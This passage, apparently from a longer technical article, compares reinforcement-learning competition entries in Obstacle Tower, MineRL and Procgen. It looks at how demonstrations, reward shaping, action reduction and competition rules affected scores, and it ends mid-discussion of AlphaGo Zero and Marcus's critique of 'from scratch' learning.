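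The human figure comes from 15 Unity employees, who practiced for five minutes and then completed an average of 15.6 floors on new towers. It is only a rough benchmark, because the tower had just 25 floors at the time and Unity had not picked the players for their skill. Karolisram, an entrant who started the forum thread *Human Performance*, reported there finishing all 25 floors on the first attempt. Another participant pointed out that pits first appear on floor 15, so a beginner who has got that far by walking straight ahead is likely to fall into one. This may partly explain the average.

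*Unity* (2018), a paper on the company's simulation platform, reports that expert players average about 50 floors of the 100-floor version. The contest winner's 19.4 floors was better than a beginner's result but far below that average.

### The final ranking

Six entries averaged at least ten floors. The table combines Unity's published scores and descriptions with the fourth-placed entrant's written account of his own agent.

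| Place | Entrant | Floors | Help reported |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 | Alex Nichol | 19.4 | Demonstrations, object classifier |
| 2 | Compscience.org | 16.0 | Fewer actions, changed rewards, chosen practice floors, KL terms on the first floors |
| 3 | Songbin Choi | 13.2 | Demonstrations, mirrored images |
| 4 | Joe Booth | 10.8 | Demonstrations of floor 10, fewer actions, changed rewards |
| 5 | Doug Meng | 10.0 | Standard image processing |
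| 6 | UEFDL | 10.0 | Separate networks for floors 0–4 and 5–9 |

Each score is an average over only five towers. Nichol's agent completed 97 floors in total. Booth's completed 54, four more than an agent would complete by stopping at floor 10 every time. Meng and UEFDL tied on floors, and their average rewards of 16.50 and 16.42 differ by the reward for four doors or keys across all five towers.

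The first version of the abstract of Pleines and colleagues' Obstacle Tower paper said that the top six entries all used human demonstrations, but the second version says that most used demonstrations or reward shaping. Unity's account does not support the first version. It mentions no demonstrations for Meng, who trained an agent for about 12 days with IMPALA, a method that gathers experience on many machines at once. UEFDL, the Finnish team that entered MineRL as UEFDRL, tried mixing replays of human games into its training, but Unity lists this among the team's side experiments rather than as part of the final agent.

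It is unclear whether Compscience.org used demonstrations. Unity says the entry's KL terms induced behaviour in a way similar to Nichol's, which suggests a policy cloned from human play, but Unity doesn't say where the behaviour came from. Only Nichol, Choi and Booth clearly had demonstrations in their final entries. They took three of the top four places, so the ranking is still evidence for using demonstrations, but weaker evidence than the original abstract implied.

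Compscience.org also trained its agent for 10 billion steps, 500 times as many as Unity's baselines. The agent averaged more than 20 floors on its training towers, according to a post on AIcrowd, the site that hosted the contest, and the team suspected that it had overfitted to them. Choi trained on all 100 public towers, keeping none for validation, and also suspected that his agent had overfitted.

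### Two places where agents got stuck

The scores cluster at two points. Teams needed an average of at least five floors in the first round to enter the second. Of the 44 teams on Unity's list of qualifiers, 33 scored between 5.0 and 5.6, so their agents usually stopped at or just after the first locked doors. Only Nichol's agent averaged more than 10.0 floors, with 16.4.

The second barrier is the box puzzle. The agent enters a room with a block and a marked goal, and has to push the block around any obstacles to the goal, which opens a door. The room also has a button that resets the puzzle, and in the first round agents could easily press it by accident. Unity moved the button away from the block and the goal for the second round, so later agents faced a slightly easier version.

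An agent can learn to use keys by chance. On the early floors a key often lies on or near the path, so an agent that keeps walking will pick one up and later find that a door opens. Lucky successes are much rarer in the box puzzle, because the agent has to push the block from the correct side, sometimes change direction, and avoid pushing it somewhere useless. The game's own reward is only 0.1, given when the block reaches the goal and not before.

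In *I Placed 4th in my First AI Competition* (2019), Booth argued that this is a problem of meaning as well as exploration. People who have played other video games already know that characters can push crates, switches open doors and puzzles can be reset. Booth thought curiosity rewards might help an agent discover the double jump that some earlier floors require, but would not teach it these relationships.

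UEFDL's results fit this view. The team trained one network for floors 0–4 and used it as the starting point for a second network on floors 5–9, which could then concentrate on finding keys. Its networks for floor 10 and above never learned the puzzle, so the team left them out. But these results come from one team with limited training, and they don't show whether a different kind of help could replace the human player's knowledge.

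### Joe Booth's agent before and after demonstrations

Booth competed without demonstrations in the first round and added them in the second. *PPO Dash* (Booth, 2019) describes the first agent, which he trained with PPO for 200 million steps on an ordinary desktop computer. It completed exactly ten floors on every test tower, enough for second place. On a set of validation towers, a version with memory averaged 10.0 floors and one without it averaged 9.2.

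The agent had other help. Booth cut the 54 actions to eight:

- do nothing
- walk forward
- walk backward
- turn left
- turn right
- walk forward while turning left
- walk forward while turning right
- jump forward

He also had a person play with the shortened list to check that progress was still possible. The reward for finishing a floor rose from 1 to as much as 4, depending on the time left, and the reward for opening a door, finding a key or solving a puzzle rose from 0.1 to 1. The agent earned 0.1 for collecting extra time and lost 1 for running out of it.

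Booth then tested several of his changes separately, with three runs of 10 million steps each. Ordinary PPO averaged 1.21 floors. PPO averaged 4.49 with fewer actions, 1.94 with different training settings, 1.24 with a shorter history of images and 1.11 with a memory. Only reducing the actions clearly helped. The test is weak evidence about the other changes, because each run was only a twentieth as long as the full agent's training. Memory, for example, seemed useless after 10 million steps, but the full agent did better with it.

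A smaller comparison suggests that the choice of actions matters more than their number. Agents with 8, 20 or 27 actions all reached about five floors, while those with 6 or 54 reached about three. The six-action list left out actions that combined walking and turning. Booth ran each list only once, so the differences could be partly luck, but they are consistent with his explanation that most of the gain came from removing unnecessary jumps.

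None of this got the agent past floor 10, even though solving the puzzle would have earned ten times the usual reward.

For the second round, Booth recorded himself solving the puzzle. He first planned to replay each recording to just before the solution, start the agent there, and move the starting point back in stages, as Salimans and Chen had done in Montezuma's Revenge. But the game did not reset completely when a level restarted, so the replays drifted out of sync with it.

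He next trained the agent directly on the recorded observations, actions and rewards, alternating them with its own play. PPO is not well suited to such data, because it compares an action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old policy that chose it, and the old policy never chose the human's actions. Learning was slow, but the agent eventually solved the puzzle some of the time and went on to complete higher floors for which it had no recordings.

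The agent still did not solve the puzzle reliably. As it mastered some towers, it forgot others, and when Booth removed the recordings, it gradually forgot the solution. Across his submissions, it passed floor 10 in each of the five test towers at least once, but never in all five on the same run. His final score of 10.8 was only 0.8 floors higher than his score without demonstrations.

The 0.8-floor rise doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstrations, because the game changed between the rounds. Booth had trouble reproducing his earlier score on the new version until he trained on all its visual styles. He also returned to the contest only about two weeks before the deadline. But the agent gradually forgot the solution without the recordings, which is good evidence that they had preserved it.

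Booth's experience also helps explain Nichol's lead. After reading Nichol's account, Booth thought that his agent had hit much the same plateau as Nichol's had before Nichol added the KL penalty. This evidence is second-hand, but it suggests that having demonstrations wasn't enough and that much of the lead came from how Nichol used them.

### Seventh place without demonstrations

Pleines and colleagues came seventh with a fairly simple network that had no memory. They trained it with plain PPO, using only the game's own rewards and no demonstrations. Unity listed every entry that completed at least ten floors, and theirs was not listed, so it must have averaged fewer.

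A later experiment left the Moorish and Future visual styles out of training. On new towers, the agent reached about floor 6 on average in familiar styles, but only about floor 1 in the two unfamiliar ones. The rules had not changed, but doors, walls and lighting looked different, and much of what the agent had learned evidently depended on their appearance. Unity's baselines had failed in the same way, completing less than one floor in an unfamiliar style, while human players still averaged 9.3.

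The contest did not test agents on unfamiliar visual styles because Unity's baselines had done so badly on them, so it is unknown whether demonstrations would have helped there. There is no obvious reason to expect that demonstrations recorded in the training styles would help, since a cloned policy can also come to depend on particular colours and textures.

The agent started from random weights, but its designers made several choices for it. The game's 54 actions are combinations of 11 movement options, and the designers kept 7 of those options. They also used *frame skipping*, in which the agent repeats each action for several steps before choosing again. If each action lasts two steps, a 200-step route takes 100 decisions, which makes a useful sequence easier to find but gives the agent less precise control.

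They also stopped training at floor 10. This sensibly saved time on a puzzle the agent was unlikely to solve, but because the agent had little or no practice beyond floor 9, the experiment cannot show whether plain PPO would eventually have learned to push the box.

Two other agents trained without demonstrations in 2019 went further than this one. Booth's first agent and Meng's both completed ten floors, but they used more elaborate training methods and, in Booth's case, extra rewards. The seventh-placed entry is better evidence of what a simple method can do with few additions.

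Pleines and colleagues wrote that agents had solved the box puzzle only with human demonstrations. Compscience.org may already have been an exception. Its agent averaged 16 floors, so it often passed floor 10, but Unity doesn't say whether the team dropped its KL terms before or after that floor.

### The agent that reached 23.6 floors

*PyTorchRL* (Bou and De Fabritiis, July 2020), from the same laboratory, is a clearer exception. It introduced a software library for reinforcement learning and used it to train an agent on Obstacle Tower. The agent averaged 23.6 floors on five test towers after about 11 days of training and more than 500 million frames.

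Their description mentions no demonstrations. The training script in PyTorchRL's *Unity 3D Obstacle Tower Environment* loads no recordings and uses PPO with an ordinary entropy bonus rather than Nichol's KL penalty. Some doubt remains because *PyTorchRL*, a post by giadefa under Compscience.org's contest username, describes the agent as a scaled-up version of the second-placed entry, which had used KL terms. The published script contains no such terms.

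The designers gave the agent three other kinds of help. First, they reduced its actions to six: turning left, turning right, walking forward, and walking forward while turning left, turning right or jumping. Unlike Booth's six-action list, this one let the agent walk and turn at once and left out walking backward and doing nothing.

Second, each new training episode began on a random floor between 0 and the highest floor reached in the previous episode. This gave the agent much more practice on difficult floors. Suppose that it completes each of the first ten floors with probability 0.8. Starting from the bottom, it reaches floor 10 in about 11 per cent of episodes. If it starts on a random floor from 0 to 10, the figure rises to

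$$\frac{1}{11}\sum_{k=0}^{10}0.8^k \approx 42\%$$

Booth had also tried starting his agent on floor 10, which seemed to make it perform worse. A mixture of starting floors may work better because the agent keeps practising the earlier ones, but nobody has compared the two directly.

Third, the designers added these rewards to the game's own:

- 1 for picking up a key
- 0.002 for detecting a box
- 0.001 for finding the place where a box belongs
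- 1.5 for putting a box in its place
- 0.002 for anything that increases the time left

With these additions, a key earned 1.1, slightly more than completing a floor. The extra rewards also arrived sooner. The agent's discount factor was 0.99, so a reward of 1 for completing a floor 300 decisions later was worth only about 0.05, while the agent received the reward for placing a box immediately.

Booth had argued that human players succeed because they already know which objects in the room matter and how they relate to each other. The small rewards for finding boxes and their destinations build that knowledge into training. The agent no longer has to discover by accident that the box and the goal are worth approaching, though it still has to learn how to push the box to the goal. The game's own reward system does not detect when the agent comes across a box or a goal, so the training program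 must do so to give these extra rewards.

This help resembles Nichol's object classifier, except that Nichol's agent received the classifier's output as it played. The PyTorchRL agent had to rely on its own image processing after training. This made it more independent in play, but its designers had still given it information during training about which objects were important.

### Comparing 23.6 with the contest scores

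Bou and De Fabritiis compare their 23.6 floors with Nichol's 19.4, but they measured performance differently. They saved copies of the agent during training and tested them on five towers. They used the highest average from five attempts as the test score, and 23.6 is the highest test score reached during training.

Choosing the best of several noisy results makes an agent look better than it is. If an agent's average over five towers has a standard deviation of one floor across attempts, the best of five attempts will exceed its true average by about 1.2 floors. Choosing the best saved copy of the agent can inflate the score further. A fair test would have used one set of towers to choose the copy and another to score it.

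The contest had a milder version of the same problem. Entrants could submit repeatedly and see how their agent did on each hidden tower. Unity received nearly 3,000 submissions. The leaderboard showed a team's latest result rather than its best, but a team could stop after a lucky result. Bou and De Fabritiis also do not say that their five test towers were those used in the contest.

Selection probably doesn't account for the whole gap. They report that the agent's test scores stayed consistently above 19.4, and giadefa's post puts them consistently above 20. The agent was probably at least about as good as the contest winner, but the size of any lead is uncertain. giadefa also wrote that the method seemed to have plateaued.

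Longer training does not appear to explain the successor's higher score either. The successor trained on 500 million frames, and Compscience.org reported a total about 20 times as large for its contest agent, though the two figures may count different things.

The PyTorchRL agent averaged more than 20 floors, and agents reach the puzzle after ten, so it must have solved the puzzle regularly. Human demonstrations were therefore not necessary. But every entry that passed floor 10 had help designed for this game. Nichol, Choi and Booth used recordings, Compscience.org changed the rewards and guided the agent's early behaviour, and its successor earned bonuses for finding and moving boxes.

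Testing whether the puzzle requires such help would mean training the PyTorchRL agent again with the same actions, starting floors and computing time but without the three box bonuses. UEFDL's failed networks for the upper floors come closest to that experiment, but they used a different algorithm. Booth's first agent received a reward of 1 for solving the puzzle but none for finding the box or its destination, and it stayed on floor 10 after 200 million steps.

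## Competition rules that limit outside knowledge

Unity ranked agents by how high they climbed, regardless of how much help their designers had given them. MineRL's organisers wanted to rank learning methods, so they restricted what a team could build into its entry. In 2021 several teams entered both the restricted research track and the nearly unrestricted intro track. One of them, WinOrGoHome, scored 645.55 in the intro track and 22.97 in the research track. Its two entries also differed enormously in how much they trained, so the gap can't be attributed to human knowledge alone.

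### What each rule prevents

A team that submits only a trained agent may have used far more computing power than its rivals, trained on private recordings or kept one lucky run out of fifty. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, add that such a team can leave extra rewards and hand-picked actions in training code that nobody else sees. MineRL's organisers therefore retrained the finalists' agents from submitted code. To stop teams from including trained weights with the code, they deleted every file above a size limit, 4 megabytes in 2019 and 30 from 2020. The official rules for 2020, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2020*, allowed public pretrained models that had never trained on Minecraft, so a retrained agent did not always start from random weights.

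The sample budget stopped teams from making up for a weak method with more practice. Each agent could take 8 million steps in the game, or about 444 full-length episodes. Skipped frames counted too, so an agent that repeated every action four times got only 2 million decisions. The organisers also fixed the hardware and training time. In 2021, each agent had four days on one graphics processor.

Retraining erases whatever a team has stored in the weights, but a hand-written rule in the code, such as "walk towards brown pixels", would survive. The organisers therefore retrained the finalists' agents on an altered version of the game. In 2020, for example, they changed the block textures, the game's dynamics and the effects of actions. Similar changes in 2019 had not stopped teams from building knowledge into the list of actions. Milani and colleagues report that entrants put much effort into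 reshaping that list by hand.

Other rules banned built-in knowledge directly. The 2020 rules gave examples of what a team could and could not do:

| Part of the entry | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A bonus for reaching unfamiliar states | A bonus for approaching tree-like objects |
| Choice between skills | A controller that learns when to switch | A switch that depends on whether the agent holds a certain item |
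| Actions | The game's own actions | A combined action such as "walk forward for 2 seconds" |
| Observations | Scaling the inputs by their average and spread | A hand-specified edge detector |

Most of the allowed choices would make sense in any game. The ban on hand-coded switching matters because a designer who writes "once the agent has three logs, start crafting" has solved the planning part of the task, even if a network learns to chop the tree.

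### Hiding what actions and items mean

In 2019 the organisers had to find such rules by reading the code. For 2020 they made the rules hard to write by hiding what the actions and inventory items meant. They used an *autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder $g$ turns its input into a list of numbers and a decoder $f$ turns the numbers back into the input.

Let $X$ be the set of ordinary actions, such as moving, turning the camera or crafting planks, and let $Z$ be the set of lists of 64 numbers between −1 and 1. The organisers trained the two networks to minimise

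$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[d(f(g(y)),\,y) + h_Z(g(y))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[h_X(f(z))\big]$$

where $y$ is a random action from $X$ and $z$ is a random point in $Z$. The term $d$ measures how much an action changes after encoding and decoding, so minimising it ensures that the agent can still take every action. The terms $h_Z$ and $h_X$ are penalties for leaving the permitted range. For $Z$, the penalty is $\sum_i \max(|z_i|-1,\,0)$, which is zero as long as all 64 numbers lie between −1 and 1. The last term makes almost any list of 64 numbers decode to a valid action. A separate encoding of the same length hid the inventory.

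At each step of the game, the agent outputs 64 numbers, which the decoder turns into button presses. The agent then receives a new picture and another 64 numbers that encode its inventory. No single number is the count of logs, and no label marks the action that crafts planks, so a designer can no longer write a rule such as "if logs ≥ 3, craft planks". A patient team might still have worked out some of the encoding and built it into its program, so the organisers changed the encoding for the final round.

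The organizers left the picture readable to encourage research on learning from pixels. The rewards stayed readable too, so a team could find the moment in each recording when the player made a wooden pickaxe by looking for a reward of 8. Two of the 2020 finalists, Rabbits and MajiManji, divided the task into stages according to the rewards collected so far.

### How entrants got a usable list of actions back

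The encoding made exploration much harder. Preferred Networks, which wrote the official sample agents, explains that picking actions at random does not work well in such a space. *SEIHAI* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports poor results even with DDPG, which is designed for continuous actions.

Many teams turned to the recorded human games, which used the same encoding. Human players take a small number of useful actions over and over, so their 64-number vectors form clumps. A method called k-means finds the centres of these clumps. Given recorded actions $a_1,\dots,a_N$, it looks for $K$ centres $c_1,\dots,c_K$ that minimise

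$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_k \|a_i - c_k\|^2$$

The program starts with $K$ guessed centres, assigns each action to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The agent then picks one of the $K$ centres and sends it to the game, without needing a description of what that centre does, such as walking forward while swinging an axe. The organisers' tutorial, MineRL's *K-means exploration*, reduces 100,000 recorded actions to 30 centres and notes that even choosing randomly among them explores the game far more sensibly than sending random vectors.

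Averages preserve rare actions poorly, though. Crafting a wooden pickaxe makes up about 0.01 per cent of recorded actions, so it would appear only about ten times in a sample of 100,000, while each of 30 groups would hold more than 3,000 actions on average. Those ten examples have little effect on the sum, and k-means may absorb them into a larger group. The agent would then have no way to make the pickaxe. Common actions can also disappear. A finalist remarks in *Obfuscated actions + KMeans analysis* (karolisram, 2021) that agents sometimes had no action for looking up.

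Teams found several remedies. NoActionWasted used 150 centres because smaller numbers lost rare but important actions. Preferred Networks clustered the actions that changed the inventory separately from those that did not. Mao and colleagues did the same for chopping and digging, with 30 centres for each group. For crafting, they kept only the actions that changed the inventory.

That last step could make learning unnecessary. The recordings had narrowed the crafting actions to a list so short that Mao and colleagues' agent could choose from it at random to make a stone pickaxe and a furnace. It made both items in 61 of the 72 test games in which it had reached stone.

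Guss and colleagues write that the encoding completely prevented teams from shaping actions by hand, but the agents still benefited from human knowledge of which actions are worth taking. In 2019 a designer could remove the actions that experts almost never used, and in 2020 a clustering program achieved much the same result using the experts' recordings.

### The 2020 results

A team called cit-ec.de led the first published ranking for 2020 with 72.51 points, ahead of HelloWorld with 39.55 and michal_opanowicz with 13.29. The organisers later disqualified cit-ec.de for breaking the rules. Kanervisto and colleagues mention this in a footnote but do not say which rule the team broke. The best valid score is therefore HelloWorld's, from the agent that Mao and colleagues describe.

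The reason is unknown, so it is unclear from this case whether anyone bypassed the encoding. But the case shows that an entry can get through retraining on a changed game, win, and be reported by the organisers as a success before they discover a violation. The rules for MineRL's 2022 BASALT contest, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, allow disqualification at any time and compare it to a journal retracting an article.

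HelloWorld's average of 39.55 over 200 test games is close to the 35 points an agent has after getting as far as stone, but only 9 games ended there. In 72 games the agent scored nothing, often because it had started in water, in a desert or on a cliff, far from any tree. In 61 others it made a stone pickaxe and a furnace, for at least 99 points, and in 14 of those it also found iron ore. These 61 games accounted for about 88 per cent of all the points.

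### The same teams under free and strict rules

In the 2021 intro track, teams could use readable actions, scripts, extra rewards and as much computing power as they liked, while the research track kept the strict rules. Six of the ten best teams in the intro track also appear among the leading entries in the research track:

| Team | Free rules | Strict rules, first round | Strict rules, final round |
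|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 10.55 | 22.97 |
| X3 | 442.38 | 68.12 | 76.97 |
| zhongguodui | 349.97 | 11.08 | 8.84 |
| MCAgent | 323.82 | 17.70 | – |
| xianyu | 79.06 | 16.71 | – |
| PA-P | 69.50 | 54.94 | – |

In the first round of the research track, the organisers scored agents that the teams had trained. In the final round, the organisers trained the agents themselves, using the teams' code. A dash means Kanervisto and colleagues list no final-round score for the team.

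WinOrGoHome's free-rules agent found 21 diamonds in 100 episodes, the first in any MineRL contest. A diamond requires every earlier item, so each of those episodes earned the full 1,571 points. Together they contributed about 330 points to the agent's average score of 645.55. The other 79 episodes averaged about 400 points, between the total scores for reaching an iron ingot (291) and an iron pickaxe (547). Even in those episodes, the agent scored far higher on average than the strict-rules entries.

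X3 reported that its free-rules agent made an iron pickaxe in 70 per cent of runs and found a diamond in 10 per cent. These rates would give an average score of at least 485, above the official 442.38, so they probably come from other test runs or from rounding up.

No agent found a diamond under the strict rules. WinOrGoHome's 22.97 is a little above the 19 points for making a wooden pickaxe, and X3's 76.97 falls between the score for obtaining stone and the 99 points for having both a furnace and a stone pickaxe. *JueWu-MC* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes X3's strict entry and gives its success rate at each of seven stages. Multiplying these rates implies that it found iron ore in about 34 per cent of games and made an iron pickaxe in about 4 per cent, which would give an average score of around 114. Lin and colleagues measured more than 100 in their own tests and blame the lower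 official score on a newer version of the MineRL software.

### Knowledge or computing power?

WinOrGoHome's free-rules agent had a lot of built-in knowledge. Its designers chose 20 useful actions, blocked some of them when they made no sense, added rewards, and gave the agent running counts of the items it had collected. But it also trained with PPO on 2.5 billion frames, about 310 times the strict limit of 8 million. At Minecraft's normal speed, that is nearly four years of play, compared with less than five days under the strict limit.

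The strict entry did not use its 8 million frames, learning instead entirely from recorded games with an improved version of NoActionWasted's method from the year before. The two entries differed in knowledge, computing power and learning algorithm, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the 28-fold gap between their scores. Measuring the value of the knowledge would require retraining the free-rules agent with only 8 million frames, which nobody has reported doing.

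X3's two entries are better evidence for the value of knowledge. Its free-rules agent followed a *behaviour tree*, a hand-written plan of conditions and actions, for everything except chopping trees. It recognised certain blocks by colour and had ready-made actions such as clearing a whole vein of ore. A hand-written plan needs no training, so extra computing power can hardly explain how this agent got past the early stages. The sample limit didn't obviously hold back X3's strict entry either. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it passed the best earlier score after 0.5 million samples and reached 100 points after 2.5 million. Still, comparing how well a script and a learning agent play doesn't show how much the same knowledge would help a learner.

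Scripted crafting raised a deep Q-network's score sevenfold in the controlled experiment, which also suggests that built-in knowledge helps. The item-by-item results from 2021 are consistent with this, since many agents under the strict rules got stuck just before the wooden pickaxe, while the best agent under the free rules did not.

The 2019 and 2020 competitions can also be compared, because both had the 8-million-frame limit but in 2020 the organisers hid the meaning of the actions. The average of the nine best final scores fell from 25.84 to 16.42. Only seven teams scored above zero in 2020, including the disqualified winner. Without that team, the average drops to about 8.4, a third of the 2019 figure. The drop probably overstates how much hand-shaped actions had helped. The encoding removed the designers' knowledge, but it also replaced a plain list of buttons with 64 unlabelled numbers,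 which would have been harder to learn from in any case. The entrants also differed, and the pandemic may have limited how much some teams could work.

Being allowed to use outside knowledge did not guarantee a good score. PA-P gained less than 15 points from it, and X3's entry under the strict rules would have come eighth in the free track.

### The cost of enforcing the rules

A program can check a limit on frames or training time, but a person has to decide whether code contains knowledge of Minecraft. In 2019 a committee spent more hours on this than planned, and entrants asked so many questions about the rule on so many channels that they never got one complete answer. In 2021 the organisers read the finalists' code in both rounds and asked teams to explain doubtful parts. Under that year's rules, published by AIcrowd, a team could appeal before losing its place.

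In a forum thread titled *can we use demonstrations given last year*, one team asked whether it could use the readable recordings from 2019 to interpret the encoded ones. Comparing the two might have revealed what many of the vectors meant. The rules seem to have prohibited this, since they limited teams to the supplied data and banned attempts to bypass the encoding.

X3's winning entry shows how fine the distinctions could be. Lin and colleagues write that they shaped the reward for chopping trees so that it increased as the agent approached states where it would earn points. The rule banned bonuses based on hand-coded functions of the state. A bonus that a program calculated from recordings might be acceptable, but they do not make clear how they calculated theirs. The organisers checked the entry and let it stand.

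The strict rules probably also put people off by making the contest difficult. Individual sign-ups fell from 1,115 in 2019 to 707 in 2020 and 468 in 2021, although the number of teams rose from 47 to 95 before dropping to 59. Kanervisto and colleagues concluded that the restrictions had limited active participation to people highly skilled in reinforcement learning, so they added the free track. Submissions then rose from 490 to 1,190.

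### What the rules leave in

A team can follow every rule and still use its knowledge of Minecraft to design its system. Mao and colleagues divided the task into five parts: chopping trees, making a wooden pickaxe, digging stone, making stone tools and searching for the rest. They trained a separate agent for each part. The controller that switched between these agents learned from recordings, as the rules required, but the researchers chose the five parts themselves.

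X3 left more of the division into stages to a program, which treated a reward that took a long time to earn as a separate stage and merged rewards that came close together. People then chose the method for each of the seven stages, including imitation for the wooden pickaxe, PPO for finding iron ore and random choice among three actions for the furnace. They could tell which stages depended on vision and which on a fixed sequence of steps. For the wooden pickaxe, the program also found the most common sequence of actions in the human games and discarded recordings that departed from it. This sequence is close to a crafting script, but it came from the data. Ten cloned policies then voted on each move.

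Guss and colleagues acknowledge that entrants' knowledge of Minecraft influenced their choice of hierarchical methods. No encoding of actions can hide that the game has a chain of tools. To address this, they propose training the same code on a second game. The encoding makes this practical, because an agent that reads and writes lists of 64 numbers does not need a new interface for each game.

### Testing one method on many games

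Another 2020 contest already tested entries on several games, using Procgen, a set of small video games with procedurally generated levels. Entrants could practise on 16 of the games, and the organisers kept four more secret. Mohanty, Poonganam and colleagues explain in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* that each team submitted one training program, which the organisers ran separately on every game for 8 million steps and at most two hours. In the generalisation track, an agent trained on 200 levels of a game and was tested on 1,000 randomly chosen levels.

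Since the games use different scoring scales, the organisers converted each agent's average return $R$ to

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are approximate limits for that game. They then averaged the results over all 20 games. A script that solves one game adds at most 0.05 to this average, and nobody can write a script for a game they have never seen. The organisers didn't have to hide what the actions meant.

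The winning team, TRI, scored 0.608 for generalisation, while the organisers' PPO sample agent scored 0.200. A team called MSRL came second with 0.529, also using PPO. It left the basic algorithm unchanged but searched extensively for better settings, adjusted the network's size and added a penalty for large weights. These changes closed about four fifths of the gap between the sample agent and the winner. Much of a new algorithm's apparent advantage in such a contest may therefore come from careful tuning, which also takes human effort and computing power. The teams made 4,805 submissions in all, and the cap of 8 million steps applied to each training run, not to the search for good settings.

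TRI also built some knowledge of the games into its agent, which lost 0.1 points whenever it chose to do nothing. This mild form of reward shaping suits fast arcade games but would be a handicap in a game where waiting is sometimes the right move. The secret games were a weak check on such design choices because they belonged to the same family as the public ones and made up only a fifth of the final score, down from half in the previous round.

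## What learning from scratch still takes for granted

A contest can ban recorded play, extra rewards and hand-picked actions, but someone still has to choose the agent's network, learning algorithm and settings. Researchers who say an agent learned "from scratch" mean it learned without certain kinds of help, but they do not all exclude the same kinds. The phrase is hard to apply even to its best-known examples, such as programs that taught themselves Go, a method for exploring Montezuma's Revenge, and agents that found diamonds in Minecraft.

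### Degrees of "from scratch"

In the usual sense, an agent learns from scratch if it starts from random weights and trains on the task's own reward without demonstrations. A stricter definition can exclude several other kinds of help:

| Kind of help | An agent that had it |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Nichol's Obstacle Tower agent, which began by copying human play |
| Pretrained weights | SneakySquids' Minecraft agent, which started from GPT-2 |
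| Added rewards | The PyTorchRL agent, which earned a bonus for finding boxes |
| Hand-picked actions | Booth's Obstacle Tower agent, which had 8 actions instead of 54 |
| Hand-made inputs | WinOrGoHome's Minecraft agent, which received running counts of its items |
| Special access to the simulator | Salimans and Chen's Atari agent, which started from saved points in a game |
| Tuning on the same task | MSRL's Procgen agent, whose makers searched extensively for better settings |

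An agent can do without some of these and still rely on others. The agent that came seventh in Obstacle Tower learned from scratch in the usual sense, with no demonstrations, pretrained weights or added rewards, but not in the stricter sense, because its designers had shortened its list of movements.

Simulator access and tuning are easy to overlook because neither is visible in the finished policy. If a team trains agents with 50 combinations of settings for 8 million steps each and publishes only the best run, the agent seems to have needed 8 million steps, but the team used 400 million to produce it.

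### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016 after training partly on games between human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) presented the program as part of a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance "with no human input".

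Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how the program learned by playing against itself. A neural network looks at a position $s$ and produces a probability for each move and an estimate $v$ of who will win. Before each move, the program plays out 1,600 short simulations, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

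$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move, $P$ is the probability the network gave it, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high $P$ that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update $Q$ for every move that led there. The program then chooses its real move according to how often the search tried each one.

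The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so training pulls the network towards the search. If $p$ is the network's list of move probabilities, $\pi$ the search's list, and $z$ the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), training minimises

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \lambda\|\theta\|^2$$

where the last term discourages large weights. The middle term is the loss used in behavioural cloning, with the search as the demonstrator. AlphaGo Zero in effect produces its own demonstrations, which get better as the network improves.

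Self-play also makes sparse rewards less of a problem. Two players who move at random still finish a game of Go, and one of them wins, so the program has a result to learn from after the first game. A random player in Obstacle Tower, by contrast, may never solve the box puzzle.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. That match is poor evidence about the value of human data because the programs also had different networks. In a separate test, the researchers trained several network designs on the same set of self-play games. The newer type of network added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, a rating system in which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Combining the move and value predictions in one network added roughly another 600.

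The researchers also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted 60.4 per cent of them correctly and at first played better than the self-taught program. The self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours, although it was worse at predicting human moves. But the human-trained network was never trained further through self-play, so the experiment does not show whether human games would have been a useful starting point.

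AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it began with human games and then used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. Master also had hand-made inputs and a different way of evaluating positions, so human games may not be why it lost. Still, the result shows that a program could become the strongest Go player of its time without human games. But in StarCraft II, DeepMind's agents were much weaker without human data.

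Silver and colleagues list the domain knowledge in AlphaGo Zero, by which they mean anything that somebody would have to replace before it could learn another turn-based game:

- the rules, which the search uses to work out the next position, the legal moves and the final result
- a scoring method that works even when a game ends before the players have settled every boundary
- the 19 × 19 grid, which determines the shape of the network's input
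- the symmetries of Go, including the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game

The list does not include tuning. The researchers used an automatic method to choose the search settings that made the program play Go best, based on a preliminary training run, and tuned them again before the 40-day run. AlphaGo Zero had no demonstrations, added rewards or pretrained weights, but it had a perfect simulator and search settings tuned for Go.

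### Marcus's objection

The researchers described their program as starting "tabula rasa", or as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this is an overstatement. Marcus, a psychologist, writes an agent's cognition as

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

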